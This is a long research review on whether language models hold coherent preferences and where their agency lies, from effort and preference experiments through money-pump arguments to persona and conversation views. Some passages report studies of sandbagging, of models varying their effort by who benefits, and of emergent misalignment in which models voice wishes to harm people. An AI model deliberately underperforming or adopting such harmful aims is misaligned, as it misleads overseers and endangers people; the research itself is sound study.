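The judges rated texts higher when the prompt appealed for effort, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement. The appeal made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, whereas a preferred outcome made them less than two words longer. Texts for preferred outcomes were no better than the ordinary texts that the appeal had improved on, so the models had not already reached their limit. Larger differences in utility did not reliably lead to larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference.

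The result is limited because more than half of the comparisons between preferred and low-ranked outcomes ended in a tie, and the interval does not rule out a small effect. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models, because of the cost.

One objection is that the models could tell the scenario was fake. If no sponsor exists, a model that cares about saving lives has no reason to write a better essay. Ackerman replies that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and changed the models' work. He also reports that two other models checked the models' written reasoning and found signs of belief in the scenario much more often than signs of suspicion.

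The reply about harmful outcomes is only partly convincing. A model trained to avoid helping with harm might react to the description of a bioweapon even if it didn't believe anyone would build one. Its worse work shows that it took in the described outcome, but it may not have thought the outcome was real. The written reasoning is more direct evidence of what the model believed, although a model can doubt a scenario without writing that down.

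Another explanation is that developers train models to do equally good work whoever benefits, much as a doctor should treat every patient with the same care. But then one would expect the models to do their best every time, and they did better when asked to make more effort. They had held back some quality even when their answers elsewhere ranked the outcome at stake very highly. This is evidence against treating these rankings as desires, at least in the models tested.

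*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly fits preferences to models' answers to direct questions, then uses them to predict play in the final round of games, when a player no longer has to plan ahead. The mismatch between predicted and actual play was most consistent for the model's own payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, it varied by game and model.

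### Behaviour that matches stated preferences

Other experiments have found that models' behaviour matches their stated preferences. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 most often named subjects such as consciousness and understanding. The researchers then let each model explore a virtual building with four rooms of letters. One room held letters about the model's stated interests, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

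In nine of ten sessions where Opus 4 could move freely, it went first to the room that matched its interests. On average, 42% of the letters it read came from that room, compared with the 25% expected if it had no preference. In further sessions, the researchers charged or paid models to enter rooms, setting the amounts to discourage visits to their favourite. Overall, they report reliable correlations between models' stated preferences and their behaviour, though these were clearer for some models than for others.

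The match might have a simpler explanation than a stable interest in consciousness. A letter about philosophy gives a model more to respond to than a request to list facts, and many models with no special interest in the subject might prefer it for that reason. Reading a letter also takes no more effort than answering a question. Still, the model had to act on its preference repeatedly during a session while the alternatives remained available.

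Tagliabue and Dung got less stable results from a 42-item questionnaire, which they gave to the same models and one other. It asked about matters such as autonomy and purpose in life. The models' ratings changed when the researchers added irrelevant instructions, such as to put a flower emoji after every word, even though the questions still meant the same thing. The changes were not purely random, but they make the ratings poor evidence of a lasting attitude.

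Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, examined whether models act on their preferences without being told to. They were concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model can sandbag to pursue its own goal only if its preferences influence its behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

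In *Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, preferences may have affected how hard models worked. When a task led to a donation, how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money. This is the clearest evidence that models sometimes work harder for some outcomes than for others. It may be compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's result, because continuing or stopping is a single decision, much like picking one of two options, whereas the quality of an essay depends on thousands of small word choices. No experiment has yet compared persistence and essay quality on the same models and outcomes.

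### Decisions about patients

A study from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research tested models on decisions with uncertain results. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models patient records and asked for the probability that the patient had a particular condition, such as diabetes. In a separate prompt, the model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer the decision. If the probability is *p*, the expected costs of these options are

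- diagnose: (1 − *p*) · cost of a false alarm
- rule out: *p* · cost of a missed case
- defer: cost of deferring.

Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed case 4 and a deferral 0.5. A consistent chooser would rule out the condition when its probability is below 12.5%, make the diagnosis when it is above 50%, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues worked in the other direction and inferred the relative costs from each model's stated probabilities and decisions. They then checked how many decisions were the best ones given those costs. They also asked the models which costs they used, and made the same check with the answers:

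| Model | Decisions that fit the inferred costs | Decisions that fit the costs the model reported | Decisions that fit newly inferred costs when the prompt included the model's own probability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |

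A single set of costs thus explained most of each model's decisions, but the models described those costs poorly. Some of this consistency is also easy to achieve, because in some settings the models almost always deferred, and a zero cost for deferring perfectly fits a chooser that always defers.

Adding a model's own probability estimate to the prompt made its decisions more consistent, but it also changed the inferred costs. The models deferred less often, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The estimate came from the same model and patient record, so it should have given the model no new information. The models' willingness to defer looks like a weak preference, since it depended on whether the prompt stated a probability they could have worked out themselves.

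Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The models' decisions usually moved in the requested direction, but often too far or not far enough. GPT-5's decisions moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. These results count against the idea that a model's one stable preference is to do what the prompt asks, although the models may have tried to follow the instruction and made mistakes.

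### Which preferences carry over

Models' aversion to causing harm carries over most widely. They refuse harmful requests, and the quality of their work fell when success would fund something harmful. A persona written to enjoy cruelty can weaken this aversion, but it is otherwise a good candidate for a strong preference. This may be because developers train models to avoid harm in many different situations, whereas they have little reason to train a model to translate better when doing so would save 60 giant pandas.

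Preferences between activities also seem to carry over to behaviour, at least in some Claude models. Rankings of outcomes in the world carry over less widely. They predict choices between new pairs of outcomes, and similar preferences predict which cause a model recommends for a donation, but that question is close to the one researchers use to measure the preferences. Their effect on how much effort a model makes is doubtful. Models' reports of their own decision rules are the least reliable predictor of their behaviour, as the medical decisions show.

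Under the predictive definitions of agency, whether a model counts as an agent would therefore depend on which behaviour is being predicted. A utility function over outcomes might predict the model's advice about donations fairly well but the quality of its essays hardly better than a guess. An interpretationist would normally expect a desire to affect many kinds of behaviour. A person who wants to save pandas, for example, will recommend panda charities, work harder for them and give up other things. The goal of proving Fermat's Last Theorem did affect Claude's work this broadly, although people had set that goal.

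## Whether exploitation forces choices to be coherent

Fitted utilities predict only some of a model's behaviour. An older argument implies that this limitation is temporary. A system with inconsistent preferences will accept trades that together guarantee a loss, so pressure to avoid losses should push capable systems towards a single utility function. Whether this follows depends on which inconsistencies a trader can exploit and whether a language model can lose anything.

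### The money pump

Suppose a chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay $1 to trade any of them for one it likes better. It starts with A and $100. A trader offers C in return for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. The chooser accepts every offer and ends up with A again, but only $97, and the trader can start another round.

The argument that this chooser faces a sure loss has five premises:

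1. Its preferences form a cycle.
2. It would pay some amount for each exchange.
3. It judges each offer by itself, ignoring earlier and later ones.
4. Its preferences stay the same while the trading goes on.
5. It would rather have A and $100 than A and $97.

The third premise looks weak, since a chooser that knew about all three offers in advance could refuse the first. Decision theorists have therefore designed money pumps that are supposed to work even on such a chooser.

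A prompt-dependent model violates the fourth premise, so the trader needs only two options to exploit it. Suppose Gemma-3-27B would pay to exchange a maths problem for a story by default, and would pay to exchange the story for the maths problem after the mathematician paragraph. The trader could then collect a fee each time by adding and removing the paragraph. Nobody has run this experiment. It is also less clear that such a chooser is irrational. Someone who sells a winter coat every spring and buys another every autumn loses money each year, but their needs really do change. In the model's case, however, the trader decides when the preference changes.

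An argument from money pumps to a prediction about AI needs two more claims. The first is that theorems prove that any system we can't represent as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the system cares about and worse in none. The second claim is that sufficiently advanced systems won't choose dominated strategies. If both claims are true, we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced systems as maximising expected utility.

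### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), denies the first of these claims. He went through the results that AI safety researchers usually cite and found that none of them proves it:

| Result | What it says | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | A chooser satisfies the four axioms if and only if some expected utility function represents its preferences | It does not mention losses |
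| Savage's theorem | A similar equivalence, with probabilities also derived from preferences | It does not mention losses |
| Dutch book theorem | Someone can induce a chooser to accept bets that guarantee a loss if and only if its degrees of belief violate the rules of probability | It does not constrain preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

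Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses, but they assume things about how the chooser behaves during a series of trades. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money pump for each of the four axioms. Thornley points out that the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the chooser satisfies completeness. So the case for all four axioms depends on the pump for completeness.

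Part of the dispute is about the word "theorem". Some critics use "coherence theorem" for any proof that avoiding a certain kind of loss requires a certain kind of consistency, which clearly includes the Dutch book theorem. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *There are no coherence theorems* made the more substantive objection that Thornley would need a stronger case against completeness and against other possible routes to a sure loss.

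### Preferences with gaps

Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference between options, indifference and a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness rules out this second case, the preferential gap, so it is not a trivial requirement, even though a chooser faced with two options has to do something.

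The pump for completeness exploits such gaps. The chooser starts with the egg and a dollar. A trader offers to swap these for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. The chooser has no preference in either trade, so it may accept both and end up with the egg but not the dollar. However, its preferences don't require it to accept. Thornley suggests that it could adopt a policy of never choosing anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading away the egg and the dollar, it would then refuse to accept the egg alone. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this policy protects it from every pump for completeness and never makes it act against a preference.

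In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen proved more general results of this kind. His agents compare whole plans. Among the plans that are acceptable now, they pick any that none of the others strictly dominated at an earlier point. He proved that these agents never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when outcomes are uncertain. Petersen wrote partly to refute John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that preference gaps do lead agents into dominated strategies.

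Petersen also considers whether such an agent would gradually fill the gaps in its preferences and end up behaving as if they were complete. In his example, a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay, since either plan was acceptable at the start. He proves that agents that don't know which choices lie ahead keep some gaps, however many choices they face.

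Some answers from language models may reflect gaps in their preferences. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever option came first, and Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as indifference. Adding one dollar to the money would test this interpretation, because an indifferent model should then take the money in both orders. If it kept answering "A", it would have either a gap or a bias towards the letter.

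A gap poorly describes how the mathematician paragraph affected Gemma, though. A chooser with a gap prefers neither option and has no reason to pay to swap one for the other, whereas Gemma ranked the tasks under both prompts and ranked them differently. Thornley's policy also requires a record of what the chooser has turned down. A model in a new conversation has no such record unless the surrounding software supplies one.

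### Committees and hidden state

Wentworth had earlier described another way to avoid exploitation without a utility function, in *Why Subagents?*. His example is an agent that prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and both toppings together to either one. It won't trade pepperoni alone for mushroom alone, or the reverse, so no utility function over toppings describes it. But nobody can money-pump it, because it never pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it started.

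It behaves like a committee of two members, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushrooms, each of whom can veto any exchange. Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. If the number of options is finite, the committee needs only a finite number of members.

The same idea covers choices that depend on how the chooser got where it is. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states, although they look the same from outside. If the person cannot move directly from one to the other, their preferences need not contain a cycle. According to Wentworth, financial markets work like this. The distribution of wealth among traders is a hidden state, and two markets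 with identical prices can respond differently to the same offer because different traders hold the money. So a market as a whole does not, in general, have a utility function, even though it is hard to exploit.

A language model's context resembles this hidden state. The context only grows during a conversation, so the model never returns to exactly the same state, and its earlier choices can affect its later ones without creating a cycle. But counting every context as a new state raises the triviality objection again, because no model could then have a cycle, however much money it lost.

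Language models differ from Wentworth's cases in two further ways. First, anyone using a model can restore an earlier context by opening a new conversation, whereas no outsider can restore an earlier distribution of wealth in a market just by asking, because traders do not spontaneously hand their wealth to one another. Second, each member of the pizza committee can veto an exchange, whereas a prompt puts one persona in charge, so the assistant cannot veto what the mathematician gives away. A model would be as safe from exploitation as the committee if it made only exchanges that all its personas favoured, but its choices would then have to depend much less on the prompt.

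Being safe from money pumps is also a weaker property than having a utility function. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker who defends utility maximisation concedes this and adds a second requirement, that the system not pass up free money. A committee with vetoes can fail that requirement. Suppose one exchange would give the pepperoni member three units of utility and take one from the mushroom member, and another would do the reverse. If the committee votes on them separately, it rejects both, although each member would gain two units if both went ahead. It can avoid this by voting on whole plans, as Petersen's agents do, without needing a single ranking of pepperoni and mushroom.

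### Goldstein's argument about next-word prediction

These objections say that a capable system could avoid sure losses without being coherent. Goldstein argues that a language model can't avoid them at all when it answers each question separately, because of how it produces text. A model trained on many people's writing will give some probability to several different rankings of the same options. The cycle in his example of A, B and C comes from adding up the rankings that favour each answer:

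| Ranking | Probability | Adds to A over B | Adds to B over C | Adds to C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B > C > A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C > A > B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C > B > A | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each of the four rankings is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the software outputs the more likely answer to each of three separate questions.

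Sampling makes a model more vulnerable, because a trader can then exploit even a single pair of options. Suppose that a trader may repeat a refused offer in a new conversation, and that the model accepts each paid exchange as often as it would choose the offered option over the one it holds. If that happens 60% of the time, a full round of three exchanges takes five offers on average. Even if the model chooses A over B 90% of the time, a trader can move it from B to A and back in about 11 offers on average. A more decisive model takes more offers to exploit, but its randomness still makes it exploitable.

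Goldstein gives a similar argument for bets. The model has to give the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $100 if some event happens. In the example, events A and B can't both happen. The model puts 40% probability on the view that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, 30% on the view that the figures are 10% and 20%, and 30% on the view that they are 20% and 10%. Its most likely answers are $30 for A and $40 for B. Two of the three views make "A or B" 30% likely, so its most likely answer for that bet is also $30. It will buy the first two bets for $70 and sell the third for $30. Whatever it wins on A or B it has to pay out on the third bet, so it loses $40 in every case. A person unsure which of the three views is right would average them and price the bets at $21, $25 and $46, which are consistent.

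Goldstein argues that more training won't solve this, because training penalises a model for being too certain about text that varies, and text about preferences and probabilities varies too. He assumes that the model's answers to different questions reflect the same probabilities over rankings. A model could avoid the problem by treating some questions as basic and making its other answers agree with them, but it would then predict human text less accurately.

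### How far this mechanism reaches

His mechanism can produce only weak cycles. Take the three statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". In any strict ranking, at least one of them is true and at most two are, because all three together would form a circle. Averaging over any set of rankings gives

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2,

a condition that *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* calls one of the triangle inequalities. In Goldstein's example the sum is 1.8. Since it can never exceed 2, the three probabilities can't all be above two-thirds. They reach that limit when the model divides its probability equally among A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B.

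If a model gives each of the three answers in a cycle a probability of 90%, the probabilities sum to 2.7, which no distribution over rankings can explain. Something in the prompts must have changed the distribution from one question to the next. This is visible only in the probabilities, because software that always picks the more likely answer makes a 60% preference look certain.

Goldstein's mechanism also produces no cycles in the likelier answers when a single ranking has more than half the probability, because that ranking then determines the likelier answer in every comparison. Any such cycle must include at least one answer with a probability of two-thirds or less, so the mechanism is unlikely to produce one in decisive models such as GPT-4o. Goldstein's claim that intransitivity is guaranteed is therefore too strong for a model that always picks the likeliest token, though it holds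 for one that samples.

Order effects are a form of prompt sensitivity that can produce a near-certain cycle. A model that always picked the first option would choose A over B, B over C and C over A if the questions listed them that way. The options themselves can have a similar effect. In an experiment by Tversky, people chose between gambles that ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00, with the chance of winning rising in small steps as the prize fell. Some people ignored the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize, but took the better chance when the gambles were far apart. This rule produces a cycle because the feature people attend to depends on which pair they are comparing.

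Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, gave gambles of this kind to 20 open models, in 30 combinations of gambles and question format. They read the choice probabilities from the first token and averaged them over both orders of the gambles. The triangle inequalities held in 25 to 28 of the 30 combinations on average, depending on the sampling temperature. Most of the results are therefore compatible with Goldstein's mechanism, but they support it only weakly, because a model that chose each gamble half the time would also pass. Gemma 3 27B passed in only five or six combinations. Its choices must have depended on which gambles the question compared, since averaging would have cancelled out a bias towards the first option. Of the 330 cycles found across all the models, 222 ran in the direction that Tversky's rule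 predicts.

Moral choices fit less well. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was worse, where each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or sanctity. They tested each model on 12 sets of choices. A single ranking matched the more likely answers in 36 of the 60 sets, but a mixture of rankings could explain the probabilities in only 13. With seven options, a mixture has to satisfy conditions beyond the triangle inequalities, so this test was harder to pass than Song and colleagues'. Order effects probably account for many of the failures, because each set used only one order of presentation, and reversing it changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all of a model's sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent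 ranking, but they report that for three of those four, the ranking matched none of the individual sets.

But wording and order can't be the whole explanation. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The choices remained significantly inconsistent with a single ranking even with the wording and order fixed. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

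Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer, a view close to Goldstein's. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did, but the number of rankings varied widely. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. DeepSeek-R1 also needed about four for questions about half-lives, where there is a correct answer and presumably nothing to value. At least some of the rankings must therefore be competing guesses about facts, and some that look like competing values could be too.

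### Answering with earlier choices in view

Goldstein points out a way around his result, which assumes that the model answers each question in a separate conversation. In a single conversation, its earlier answers are part of the context. A powerful model that had just called two mutually exclusive events 30% and 40% likely could be certain that it should answer 70% for the chance of either. Likewise, having chosen A over B and B over C, it could refuse to choose C over A. This resembles what philosophers call resolute choice, in which someone sticks to an earlier decision even if their present preferences favour something else. Each conversation would then have its own consistent preferences, and Goldstein suggests that each might count as a separate agent.

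A model that could use its earlier answers in this way may not do so. Song and colleagues tested 12 of their models with a record of their ten most recent choices in the prompt. Without the record, the likelier answers were transitive in an average of 22.7 of the 30 combinations. With the record, the average was 11.1, and the number fell for every model. The average number of combinations that satisfied the triangle inequalities fell from 26.4 to 16.7. The results also depended heavily on the order of the questions. Across different orders, the base version of Llama 2 13B satisfied the inequalities in anywhere from none to all 30 of the combinations.

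A longer context therefore made these models' choices less consistent. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, and all of them had to choose in the first token. A stronger model that reasoned before answering might notice the conflict with its earlier choices, as Goldstein imagines. But his reply only claims that this is possible, and the only direct test so far found the opposite.

### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

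Calling a model incoherent suggests that it has failed to meet some standard. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether that standard applies to models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because norms of rationality do not apply to it.

They argue that a model trained only to predict text is like the toaster in this respect. Its internal states function correctly if they help it match its training data. That data is full of contradictions, so an accurate model of it should reproduce them. Human beliefs, in contrast, are supposed to match the world, which contains no contradictions. If developers further train a model to be truthful, it acquires a similar aim, and coherence norms then apply to it.

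For degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues rely on a proof by the philosopher James Joyce. Consider again a model that assigns a 60% probability to rain and 60% to no rain. One can measure its inaccuracy by squaring the distance between each probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0, and adding the results. Its inaccuracy is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If it assigned 50% to each, its inaccuracy would be 0.50 in either case. Joyce showed that any set of probabilities that violates the rules of probability has a consistent alternative that is closer to the truth whatever happens. A system that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be consistent even if nobody offers it a bet.

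This argument is about beliefs, and it is hard to find a counterpart for preferences. No fact about the world makes it correct to prefer a story to a maths problem, so training for truthfulness doesn't push a model to rank them the same way under every prompt. Training for helpfulness sets a standard for choices, but users want different things, so a helpful model should often choose differently for each of them. The case for coherent preferences therefore has to rest mainly on the losses that incoherence causes.

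### Who would run the pump and who would pay

Within one conversation, a model can in principle see the whole series of trades and stop, so a trader who wants to exploit prompt-dependent preferences would do better to make each offer in a new conversation. This is profitable only if the model's possessions carry over from one conversation to the next and its memory of the trades does not. The trader also needs either to control enough of the prompt to change the preference or to repeat offers until the model randomly gives the answer the trader wants.

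In most experiments, nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. Goldstein's betting game gives the model an imaginary budget of $1,000, which disappears when the conversation ends. He acknowledges that a model might not care about winning such a game. If so, its bets would show little about its preferences, and the fifth premise of the money pump argument would fail, because ending up with less money would not be worse by the model's own standards.

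The loss becomes real when a model controls an account, for example as a company's purchasing agent. The trader could then be a supplier, or another automated system that has learned which phrases make the agent switch products. But the company would bear the loss, because a bad trade doesn't change the model's parameters or affect its next conversation. Goldstein also imagines people deliberately using money pumps to take resources from a dangerous system. That system would bear the loss only in the sense that it could do less afterwards.

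Any pressure towards coherence therefore reaches the model indirectly, through the people who lose money and the developers who want to keep them as customers. Developers could train the model to choose consistently, but they would only have a reason to remove inconsistencies that cost someone money. They would have no such reason to stop a model from preferring stories as an assistant and proofs as a mathematician. The company could also use a cheaper remedy than retraining, such as recording past trades and having its software block any trade in which the agent would pay more overall to get back something it had given up. This would be much like Thornley's policy, and it would stop the pump without changing the model's preferences.

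## Whether the agent is the model, the conversation or the persona

A money pump shows inconsistency only if the same agent made all the trades. If Gemma's assistant and mathematician personas are separate agents, a trader who profits from the difference between their preferences has traded with two agents, neither of which was inconsistent. Preferences that conflict across prompts could likewise belong to different agents, each with one stable utility function. Someone who accepts this can keep the coherence-based definition and still find agents in language models, though the network as a whole would not be an agent.

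The proposal needs a way to tell where one agent ends and another begins. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, call this the individuation problem: which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind? The main candidates are these:

| Candidate | What unifies it | How coherent its preferences are |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One set of weights | Least coherent, since they change with the persona |
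| Virtual instance: the model running on one conversation | A shared context and the internal states that the model computes from it | Usually more coherent, but the persona can change partway through |
| Thread: a series of virtual instances that take over one conversation from each other | The transcript | Much the same, except that a change of model can also change preferences |
| Persona within one conversation | One pattern of values in one context | More coherent, because a wholesale change of values marks a new agent |
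| Persona across conversations | The mechanisms in the model that produce the same pattern each time | Similar preferences everywhere, but beliefs can conflict |

The blogger Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks it is unproductive to ask where the thing we talk to physically exists. But whether the agent is the model, the conversation or the persona matters for a coherence-based definition, because it determines which choices a single utility function has to fit.

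### Simulators and role-play

The idea that a language model is not itself an agent predates most experiments on models' preferences. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer using the name Janus, described a model trained only to predict text as a simulator that can produce a vast range of characters. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues similarly described chatbots as playing roles. Different prompts might produce a knowledgeable physician or a paranoid conspiracy theorist.

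On one reading, this account implies that there is no agent, because the simulator has no goals of its own and its characters are too short-lived and numerous to have lasting ones. Beckmann and Butlin explain that researchers have since come to think the account understates how much post-training changes a model, because the default assistant has much the same values each time it appears.

### From the weights to the conversation

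Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that the things we talk to are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model itself for three reasons: it is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently from one context to the next. The last reason concerns coherence, and the wide differences between Gemma's personas support it.

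The hardware is also a poor candidate. One conversation can run on servers in several states, and one processor can handle many conversations at once. A virtual instance avoids both problems because it includes all the processing for one conversation, wherever that happens. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison of a virtual instance to an Amazon shopping cart. The cart runs on many machines around the world, but people still regard it as real, and customers can put things in it and find them there later.

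Chalmers calls these virtual entities quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire for something if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire, whether or not it really has it. One objection is that language models behave too erratically to be interpreted this way. Chalmers replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistency. A model may be too inconsistent to have quasi-beliefs about some subjects but still have many about others.

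This reply fits the evidence about which preferences carry over between tasks. By his standard, a model could have a quasi-desire to avoid causing harm and none about how many pandas to save. But the reply drops the requirement that one utility function fit everything a system does, so its claim is weaker than the strict definition requires. It is also based on a general impression of how consistent current models are, and a core that is stable in familiar conversations may not predict behavior in unfamiliar ones.

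Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar view from interpretationism. In a comment on a post by the blogger pauldfr, Goldstein describes each conversation with a model as its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires, and says it is misguided to look for a single set belonging to the whole model. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he and Lederman think such an agent wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever goals the prompt sets. This view is more generous in attributing desires than Goldstein's argument that token probabilities always explain a model's behaviour better than desires do. If sound, that argument should apply to a single conversation as much as to the whole model.

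Chalmers prefers the thread to the virtual instance because some services switch models mid-conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons before answering. A thread continues through the switch, but if each virtual instance is an agent, the user has talked to two agents without noticing.

### Whether anything lasts through a conversation

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that a conversation contains any lasting agent, and thinks the companion who seems to be there throughout is an illusion. Each step is a separate processing event, and a conversation with ten exchanges might run in ten different data centres. In his view, only a transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the steps, which is too little to make them parts of one mind.

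Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, read Birch as allowing that a single forward pass might have momentary mental states. A forward pass is one run of the network, which yields one token. An agent that lasted for one token could choose between A and B only once, so it could never contradict itself.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks the information that passes between the steps. When a network processes a token, it computes vectors, which the software stores for later steps to use. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some such links carry something like an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active inside the network before the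 new line began. The feature then steered the wording towards a line about a starving rabbit.

When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the stored vectors by running the transcript through the network again. If the weights are the same, the rebuilt vectors are almost identical, so the plan to end with "rabbit" is preserved. A different model would compute different vectors and might end the line with another rhyme, such as "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that a change of model brings a new mind but a change of server need not, which favours the virtual instance over the thread.

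Birch can also use the rebuilding to reply that if a new server can recover the plan from the transcript and the weights, those two things already determine what the stored vectors contain. It is still disputed whether that is enough for one mind to persist. The answer hardly affects coherence, because the same weights and transcript should produce nearly the same preferences on any server.

Keeling and Street answer Birch differently, arguing that he looks for the character inside the model when it is a pattern in the conversation between model and user. Following Dennett, they treat mental states as real if attributing them allows more efficient predictions than a complete physical description does. Suppose a user rebukes the assistant for being condescending, and it apologises profusely the next time it is condescending. The earlier exchange has shaped the later one, and this can happen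 even if a different model wrote the apology. On this point they agree with Chalmers's thread view.

### When a character is an agent in its own right

A character can be predictable without having a mind of its own. Keeling and Street imagine two people, Roberta and Callum, playing *Dungeons and Dragons* as a ruthless queen and a long-winded bard. Attributing desires to the queen and the bard predicts the game well. Attributing desires only to Roberta and Callum, including the desire to stay in character, predicts it equally well and also covers the moments when someone steps out of the game. The queen and the bard do not count as agents, because giving them minds of their own would explain nothing more.

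Keeling and Street think a chatbot is different because no player is playing the character. They argue that the network has no unified psychology apart from the assistant. They also argue that the user does not simply imagine the character in the way that the castaway in the film *Cast Away* imagines that a volleyball is his friend. Two users who test the same prediction about an assistant will get evidence that supports or refutes it for both of them, while a volleyball provides no such evidence. They present this as a case that minded characters are plausible and do not try to show that interpretationism is true.

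It is an open question whether there is a player behind the character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) contrasts two possibilities. In the first, which people often draw as a masked monster called a shoggoth, the network has goals of its own and acts as the assistant to further them. In the second, the network is more like an operating system that runs a simulation with the assistant inside it. In the first case, the assistant resembles Roberta's queen, and any coherent preferences belong to the network. In the second, the assistant is the best candidate for an agent.

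Their model is closer to the second possibility, though they are unsure how complete it is. They believe post-training refines one of the characters a network has already learned to simulate, the Assistant. They consider it risky to attribute goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a story.

Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour much more broadly. For example, models trained to write insecure code may express a wish to harm people. Their explanation is that a malicious character might write such code unprompted, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character in other ways too. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it shows only that the Assistant follows instructions, and the wider change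 does not occur. If this is right, a persona's values tend to change together, as one would expect if they belonged to a single agent.

### Personas within and across conversations

Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas. On the instance-persona view, an agent is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, an agent is the set of mechanisms that produce a persona, wherever and whenever the model uses them, so every conversation with the assistant involves the same agent.

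Both views require a way to count personas. Beckmann and Butlin draw on an experiment in which Lu and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 characters and averaged the internal activations for each character. In Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions out of the several thousand available captured 70% of the variation between characters. It took eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the main dimension ran from roles similar to the trained assistant's, such as librarian, to figures such as ghosts and demons.

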